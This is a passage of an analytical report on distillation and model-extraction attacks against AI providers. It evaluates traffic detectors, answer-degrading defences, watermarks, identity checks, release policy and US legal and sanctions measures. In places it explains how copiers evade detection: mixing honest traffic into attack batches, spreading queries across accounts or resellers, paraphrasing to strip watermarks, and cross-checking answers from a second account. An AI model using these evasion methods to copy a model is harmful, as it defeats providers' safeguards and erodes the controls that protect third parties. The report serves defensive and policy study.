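Testing with ten versions of every question favours the defence, however. A copier who wants one good answer to each of many different questions, as the s1 team did, would rarely ask two questions from the same group of similar questions and so would lose little. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that a copier who worked out the groups could send all the questions in a group through one account, where the answers stay independent.

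The method is "lossless" only for people with one account. A research team that runs a large evaluation from several accounts would get less varied answers and might not realise why. Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer such teams access without the shared randomness.

### Looking for extraction in the traffic

A single extraction query often looks harmless, so detectors usually examine many at once. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare a batch of new questions with a batch of ordinary ones. Their measure is

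D = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the ordinary batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

If both batches are ordinary, all three averages might be 0.3, so D = 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. Extraction queries built from a template resemble one another more, so their average similarity might be 0.8. If their average similarity to ordinary questions is 0.2, D = 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.7. The provider raises an alarm when D exceeds nearly all the values it takes between pairs of ordinary batches, so it needs no examples of attacks to set the threshold.

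Mixing in honest traffic quickly hides an attack, because D shrinks with the square of the attack's share. A D of 0.7 falls to 0.007 at a 10% share and to 0.00175 at 5%. In tests on batches of 1,500 questions, the detector caught every batch of pure attack traffic, 93.7% of batches with a 10% share and 59.0% with a 5% share. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. But the collection of ordinary questions must be free of attack queries. When they made up 5% of it, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

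The same method did much worse in the October benchmark, where it caught all 20 batches of QEDKS questions but none of the 20 SeqKD batches. It probably missed the SeqKD batches because their questions were mostly real requests that people had sent to chatbots, whereas QEDKS writes its questions from templates and follow-ups. The small size of the batches, 50 questions each, is a less likely reason. In the detector's original tests, attackers and honest users often sent different material, such as Wikipedia text and film reviews. The two papers share two authors, who had no reason to understate their own detector's performance.

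The benchmark also included two older detectors, SEAT and PRADA. SEAT detected every QEDKS batch and 1 of the 20 SeqKD batches. PRADA detected no QEDKS batches and 1 SeqKD batch, and it raised a false alarm on 1 of the 4 ordinary batches. Four ordinary batches are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for any of the three detectors.

Real campaigns also spread their queries across many accounts. Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba work out at about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which one busy programmer could easily produce. The average account wouldn't have filled a single batch of 1,500 in the whole campaign, so a provider would have to pool traffic from accounts it already suspects are linked, for example because they share a payment method. Anthropic says it also uses classifiers to recognise distillation, but gives no error rates.

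### How many flagged accounts are guilty

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest users when extraction is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and 1 in 1,000 is used for extraction. If its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 95 accounts used for extraction and 999 belonging to honest users.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting | 100 | 95 |
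| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged accounts, about 9%, are extracting. In general, if a share p of accounts is extracting, the detector catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

share of flagged accounts that are guilty = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The share of flagged accounts that are actually extracting rises to about 24% if the false-alarm rate is 0.3% instead of 1%. If 1 in 100 accounts were extracting, that share would be about 49% even with a 1% false-alarm rate.

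False alarms also build up over time. If a provider checks an honest account every week and each check has an independent 0.3% chance of error, the account has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because they would fall repeatedly on people whose work looks unusual, such as researchers who send thousands of questions in the same format.

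In the first example, a flagged account is still 87 times as likely to be extracting the model as an average account, so a flag is a good reason to investigate an account, though a poor reason to punish it.

### What to do with a flagged account

Wang and colleagues suggest giving flagged accounts worse answers instead of banning them. Their system, Caliber, is for models that return scores, and it adds random noise to each logit. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 2. The chance that "cat" still comes out ahead is

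Φ(2 / (√2 · σ)) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 76%,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A copier who repeats the query four times and averages the scores halves the noise, which raises the chance to 92%. The provider can prevent this by making the noise depend on the input, so that the same question always gets the same noise. The copier then has to find slightly different inputs that should get the same scores.

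The same amount of noise can ruin one model and barely affect another, so Caliber sets the noise in proportion to the typical gap between a model's two highest logits. Across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, this usually brought accuracy to within about 1% of the chosen level, and the copies generally got worse as the original model's accuracy fell. If a chatbot returns only text, there are no scores to add noise to, so the provider would have to alter the words instead.

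Wang and colleagues argue that providers can flag accounts more readily because a mistaken flag no longer means a ban. It's doubtful that honest customers would benefit. One of the test models answered 71.6% of exam questions correctly, and setting Caliber to keep 90% of that would reduce its score to about 64%. A customer flagged by mistake may never find out that they are getting a few more wrong answers than everyone else, and so, unlike a banned customer, may not know to appeal.

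Dai and Dong's "knowledge honeypot" misdirects copiers without giving them false answers. When an account looks suspicious, the provider adds a sentence to its answers that mentions an obscure but real concept, such as an obsolete theory of disease. If the copier follows up on such names, each reply will mention more of them, so the copier uses queries on facts that don't help with the skill they want.

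With 500 queries, the student's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 44.0% to 37.8% on average across five tests in medicine, finance and law. The system flagged none of 8,242 ordinary exam questions. For simulated heavy users, 95% of suspicion scores were at or below 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.6. Dai and Dong's summary omits the highest 5% of scores, where any false alarms would occur.

The trap works best on copiers that follow up on names in the answers. On a medical test, it reduced such a copier's agreement by about 8 points, compared with 2.6 points for one that chose its questions another way and close to nothing for one with a fixed list of questions. Splitting the queries across 20 sessions cut the loss to 1.1 points, which was within the margin of error.

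In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further than either paper and recommend that providers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected extractors. Secrecy matters because a copier who gets an error message can open another account, while one who notices nothing may waste months training on bad data.

But in the base-rate example, the provider would secretly alter answers for 999 honest customers to reach 95 extractors. If it alters code, a customer might build the error into a product. Researchers are at particular risk because their evaluations often use templates, which are the easiest for detectors to catch. A team measuring a model's safety or accuracy could publish results based on altered answers that no other customer receives, and nobody trying to replicate the work would know why the numbers differed.

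The benefit is also uncertain. In Jiang's tests, wrong answers at rates of up to 30% barely hurt the student's maths or programming. A provider could alter a much larger share of the answers it sends to a flagged account, which Jiang didn't test, but a copier could then detect this by sending a few of the same questions from a second account.

### Marking answers to recognise a copy

A watermark might help prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. In one common method, the provider uses a secret key and the last few words to pick a quarter of the vocabulary, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose its next word from that quarter. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sander and others, which found that a student retains traces of the watermark even if only a small part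 of its training data was watermarked. Sander and colleagues call watermarked text "radioactive".

To test a suspect model, the provider counts how many of its words fall in the favoured quarters. In 1,000 words from an unrelated model, it would expect 250, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 13.7.

A count of 300 is 3.65 standard deviations above the expected count. If the words were independent, a count at least that high would occur by chance about once in 7,600 tests.

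Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on student models trained on watermarked and unwatermarked answers. The table gives the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no watermark.

| Attack | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The watermark made no useful difference to any of the three. The QEDKS row is the most worrying, because a student that had never seen a marked answer got a result that should happen by chance about once in 38 million tests. Something other than the watermark must have caused it. Repetitive text is one possibility, since the test may count each repeat of a phrase as new evidence. A provider that relied on the p-value alone could accuse a company whose model had never seen a watermarked answer.

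Two other marking methods did no better. The light training may explain why the marks didn't pass to the students, so a larger campaign could still leave a detectable trace, but light training can't explain the false result.

Copiers can also try to remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training on them. In the benchmark, a paraphrasing program lowered a student's accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%, and translation into French and back lowered it to 48.6%. The watermark wasn't detectable even before rewriting (p = 0.309), so the test can't show whether rewriting removes one. The results do suggest that careless rewriting can make a student much less accurate.

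DuFFin, which needs no watermark, compares a suspect model's answers with the original's on 508 exam questions. The three copies agreed with the original on 25%, 25% and 47% of questions, while four models that weren't copies agreed on between 28% and 71%. A randomly chosen copy would score higher than a randomly chosen non-copy only 17% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model that scored 71% was a smaller Alibaba model from the same family as the original, so a high score may reflect shared origins or competence at exams.

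### Checking customers

Identity checks are hard to test in a laboratory because their value depends on how easily people can get round them with false documents, borrowed identities or resellers. But the checks could make other defences work better. If Alibaba's alleged campaign had been limited to 250 accounts instead of 25,000, each account would have had to send about 2,600 queries a day. At that rate, an account would fill the traffic detector's batch of 1,500 queries in about 14 hours, and ordinary usage limits might catch it sooner.

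Identity checks are weakest against resellers, who can pass every check and then forward other people's requests. A provider can require resellers to identify their own customers, but it has to trust what they report. Identity checks also do nothing about answers that honest users have posted online or that data vendors have sold. They exclude some honest users too, such as people without accepted documents and researchers who need to test a service anonymously to see what ordinary customers get.

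### Why useful answers remain useful for training

Jiang argues that these defences face a conflict because a student model learns from the same content that customers pay for. A student can still learn from a reworded answer that is correct and complete, so to protect the answer itself, the provider has to make it less accurate or less informative. Jiang presents this as a pattern in the experiments, not a theorem, and tested only one pair of related models.

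Some defences partly avoid the conflict. Hiding the reasoning withholds text that many customers don't need, and LADS makes a large collection of answers less varied without making any single answer worse. But a student can still learn from each good answer. This is clearest in Jiang's results for programming, where none of the nine defences lowered the student's score by more than 2.5 points, probably because a customer needs the whole program and the program itself shows the student how to solve the problem.

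## Release decisions and law in the light of the evidence

No defence tested so far stops a student model from learning from answers good enough to sell. A developer that lets the public query a powerful model therefore has to expect some copying. This complicates the older argument over whether to publish weights.

### Controlled access

In *Structured Access*, published in 2022, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers could treat AI systems as tools that people use without having a copy, instead of treating them only as information to publish or keep secret. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model, while users still get most of the benefit. The developer can no longer do any of these things once the weights are public.

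Shevlane added the condition that the developer must also stop users from getting round its controls by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Distillation makes that condition harder to meet, because a copier who loses an account keeps any answers they have already saved.

An API release is partly irreversible too. Suppose open-weight developers would take eight months to match a new model on their own, but six if they can query it. The API then makes a comparable downloadable model available two months earlier, and closing the API in month seven won't undo that. Publishing the weights would have made one available eight months earlier. Nobody has measured how much time API access saves for a real model.

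The cost of copying does little to protect the provider. If a copier pays a dollar each for 100,000 worked answers, it spends a thousandth of the cost of a $100 million training run. The quality of the copy matters more. In laboratory experiments, copying worked well for narrow skills with checkable answers but badly for broad knowledge. It is unclear how well exploit writing would copy, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, but building one can take many steps, and small errors compound. If that skill copies well, offering it through an API is closer to publishing it than Shevlane's argument suggests.

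### Keeping the strongest models back

A provider can respond by giving only selected customers access to its most capable model. It can check a few hundred organisations far more carefully than millions of accounts, and copiers have fewer ways to reach the model. Defenders also use the model first, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The head start was short, however. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August and is about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. This one case can't show whether Zhipu would have caught up even sooner if Mythos Preview had not been restricted.

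Restriction also leaves out defenders the company didn't choose. A hospital that can't get the restricted model, for example, may well download a Chinese one. In a July letter and statement about American firms' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China asked whether companies and cyber defenders had to choose "between expensive or restricted U.S. models and cheap, capable PRC-developed alternatives".

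### The case for open weights

People who favour open release point to the research that access to weights makes possible. For example, Tang and Yen had to retrain their teacher model to show that a willingness to accept harm can pass to a student model. A provider that sells only a model's answers can refuse to allow that kind of work.

Open weights also give customers bargaining power. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company that holds the weights doesn't have to worry that its supplier will raise the price, change the model or close the account.

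American models cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese models, according to Uren's account of the committees' findings. But a model that uses more tokens or fails more often can cost more per finished task. The committees also say that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support, so the low prices may not last.

Demand is harder to measure. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, sent 60% of its American token traffic to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese. The committees warn that such figures could greatly understate use because they exclude models that companies run themselves. But they also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could overstate the open-weight share.

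The main reply is that customers value a model nobody can take away from them, but this permanence also prevents the developer from correcting a mistake. Attackers keep their copies too, and can cheaply remove the safeguards. But many of the benefits don't depend on releasing models with the most dangerous skills. A developer could release a somewhat weaker model, or hold back the stronger one until defenders had used it. This would satisfy most companies that want a cheap customer-service model, but not security researchers who need to study the newest capabilities.

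Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. If it did, an American company running its own copy of a Chinese model could keep using that version but would have to find another source of improvements.

### Counting only the added risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that these releases should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models, web searches and other existing tools. An assessor names a specific threat, estimates the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence of what the open model adds. The assessor then considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states any assumptions. When they applied this framework to earlier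 studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of the steps.

When the method is applied to GLM-5.3, the threat is a criminal who wants to break into computers through a browser. Without the model, that person could hire a specialist, use older tools or misuse a hosted model until the provider noticed. Software updates protect against known flaws only once users install them. There is some evidence that GLM-5.3 adds to what the criminal could already do, because it built working exploits in a test where earlier open-weight models built none. It is unknown how many more successful attacks this will cause.

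How much GLM-5.3 adds depends heavily on the baseline. It adds little to what Mythos Preview can do, but Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public, so GLM-5.3 adds a good deal to what an ordinary criminal could get in July.

Repeated comparisons against a moving baseline can also hide a large change. Suppose 20 criminal groups can break into a certain kind of network, and each of ten successive model releases enables 10 more. Each developer can truthfully call its addition small, but the total has risen from 20 to 120. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. That measure is better for a hospital planning its defences, but it overstates what one release caused, since it would attribute all 120 groups to the tenth developer. An assessor could avoid both problems by measuring the total change from a fixed date and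 reporting each developer's share of it.

The method also applies to API releases. The provider would count the misuse it expects on its own service, plus whatever copies of its model could do that the open-weight models people already have cannot. For many ordinary skills, the second part is probably close to nothing.

### Using the delay

Some people would put less effort into stopping the spread and more into preparing for it. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of a bill on AI and cybersecurity, argues that every month that rivals can't copy American progress is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Preparation helps whether a dangerous model comes from copying, independent research or a leak, and nobody has to prove which.

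But a delay of four to seven months is short for most institutions. Whitesides's own bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would give the standards institute NIST 180 days to begin talking to companies about protecting their models, but set no deadline for writing the standards. Several open-weight models could come out in that time. Defenders also can't tell in advance which skill will spread next. Still, some preparation, such as getting software updates to users faster, is useful however long the delay is.

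### Whose work the models learned from

Many people have little sympathy for the providers because they trained their models on other people's writing. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) raises the objection that OpenAI and Anthropic used pirated books and scraped articles. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use (copying that American copyright law allows without permission), but that keeping a library of pirated books was not.

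The providers can answer that a copied chatbot competes directly with the original, while a chatbot trained on a novel doesn't replace the novel. American courts consider harm to the market when they decide what is fair use. But authors and newspapers say that chatbots compete with them too, and the providers never asked most of them for permission. The providers have a better argument when a company used false accounts, because lying to get access is worse than reading a public web page, but that argument doesn't justify their own use of pirated books.

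I think the objection seriously weakens the moral claim that a provider owns what others learn from its answers, but it doesn't weaken the safety argument. If a model can help somebody break into a bank, the first developer's own bad behavior doesn't make the bank's customers any safer.

The imbalance also appears in proposed law. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would let the government act against foreign companies that break an AI provider's rules on training. But it would give no similar protection to a newspaper whose website forbids AI companies to train on its articles.

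### What a provider would have to prove

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as the Reuters report in Khaleej Times notes. A provider suing in an American court would have to object to how the copier got the model's answers or what it did with them.

Breach of contract is the most direct claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. The provider would have to prove that the defendant accepted those terms, broke them and caused a loss. If a reseller opened the account, the AI company behind it may never have agreed to anything, and a company that bought transcripts from a data vendor is even less likely to have done so. Copyright law can also block such claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that X couldn't use its terms to control the copying of public posts that belonged to its users. A chatbot's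 answers go to one customer and aren't public, so another court might treat them differently.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The provider would also have to prove that the copier used improper means. Under the federal statute, misrepresentation is improper but reverse engineering is not, so the case could depend on whether the copier used false accounts. A model's ordinary answers are a weak candidate for a trade secret because the provider sells them to anyone who pays, while its hidden reasoning is a stronger one. The amount collected might also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that insurance quotes that anyone could look up one at a time might still support a claim when a bot had collected millions of them.

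Copyright probably helps providers least. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so many chatbot answers have no copyright. When a person has contributed enough to hold a copyright, that person is usually the customer, and OpenAI's terms have assigned any rights it has in an answer to the user. A provider would have to show that it owned a copyright and that the defendant copied the protected wording, not just something copyright doesn't cover, such as a method of solving equations.

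The main computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody entered a computer without authorisation or went into parts of it that were off limits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't violate the Act by misusing information from a part of the system they may enter. A customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers therefore probably doesn't violate it. A company that returns under false names after a ban is easier to sue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a violation where a company had kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. A private plaintiff usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and the cost of an investigation could meet that threshold.

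Even a provider with good account records would struggle to show what the copying achieved. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the American debate, describes how hard it is to connect particular outputs to a rival's abilities and to prosecute people overseas. The forensic tests on Kimi K3 show how hard it is to connect outputs to abilities.

These claims become even weaker once somebody publishes a copy. A person who downloads it has not signed a contract with the original provider or accessed its computers, and once thousands of people have downloaded the copy, the model is no longer secret.

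### Sanctions for copying

The White House has accused and threatened Chinese companies over distillation but has so far penalised none for it. It promised a crackdown in April 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). On 22 July its science director said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property.

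The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what suppliers may export to the companies on it, but it doesn't stop anyone from using those companies' models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. The listing may have slowed the company down, but it still released a strong model, GLM-5.3. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, to list companies for distillation.

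The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would make such penalties more likely. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. It would require the government to identify foreign companies that copy closed American models, and the resellers that supply them with accounts. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, says the Act would create a public list of offenders and make them eligible for the Entity List and for sanctions that block their property.

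As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" broadly. The definition includes getting around technical controls and using false credentials, but breaking a provider's terms against training is enough by itself. Whom the government may punish would therefore depend partly on a private company's contract. The definition also covers any foreign person, so a French start-up that fine-tuned a model on Claude's answers without permission could fall under it, while an American one that did the same would not.

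Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, and from the use of coordinated accounts. Anthropic relies on much the same signs. They can support a reasonable suspicion, but some also fit a large evaluation or a busy coding product. The definition also doesn't require proof that the answers improved anyone's model.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 on 22 April by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Huizenga also proposed adding its text to a larger bill, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* filed with the House Rules Committee. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the act,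 but may have confused the committee's vote with one by the full House. Hansen was calling for its passage on 15 November, which suggests that it had not become law by then.

At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, the same undefined phrase that Bessent used. The phrase could cover very little, since it's unclear whether ordinary chatbot answers are anybody's intellectual property. Tom's Hardware reported that China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to contain the Chinese AI industry.

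### The November computing rule

The strongest measure in force is the Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026, which covers Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres but doesn't regulate distillation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing chip export limits.

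Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a restricted customer more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed if the data centre starts using them for such a customer. Some operators that were already serving these customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

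That threshold would hinder the training of a flagship model far more than distillation. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to do the calculations that Epoch estimates went into Kimi K2.5, while the s1 team's fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Limiting computing power could even make copying more attractive, since under Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law, distillation helps most when computing power is scarce.

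The effects will differ between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, a consultant told VOA. The Business Times reported that Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and is trying to rent more in Europe. The rule applies worldwide, including in Europe, though smaller contracts with unconnected data centres might stay below the threshold.

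It's also uncertain whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say that selling computing power was not an export. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

The same rule removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The Biden administration had created that control in January 2025, and the next administration had already said it wouldn't enforce the control. The control never covered weights that a developer had published, so removing it doesn't affect downloaded models.

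### Models that people already have

The House committees' November report addresses use more directly, recommending that Chinese models be banned from federal systems and contract work and removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek under an order from the Department of Homeland Security. The other proposals will take effect only if Congress or an agency adopts them.

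| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it tries to stop | Effect on models already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved in committee; apparently not law | Collecting answers | None |
| Entity List designations for distillation | Threatened | Collecting answers, by limiting offenders' access to American technology | None |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced on 22 October | Collecting answers, through voluntary standards | None directly, but it would also support defenders |
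| Overseas computing rule | In force since 19 November | Training large new models | None |
| House committees' limits on Chinese models | Recommended | Use in government and critical infrastructure | Removal from those systems only |

The committees also want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models, which Uren considers their best idea. Such models would reduce dependence on China but wouldn't slow the spread of capabilities, because an American model good enough to replace GLM-5.3 would be just as easy for criminals to download and just as hard to withdraw.

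Removing a model is difficult even for a company that wants to. Workers in the $5 billion programme that Congress funded to replace Chinese telephone equipment could find the equipment, but a company may not know which model is inside a product it bought. The committees' recommendations therefore include a section on identifying which models are running. Better records would help honest companies remove or repair a model, but they wouldn't help remove a copy from an attacker's own server.
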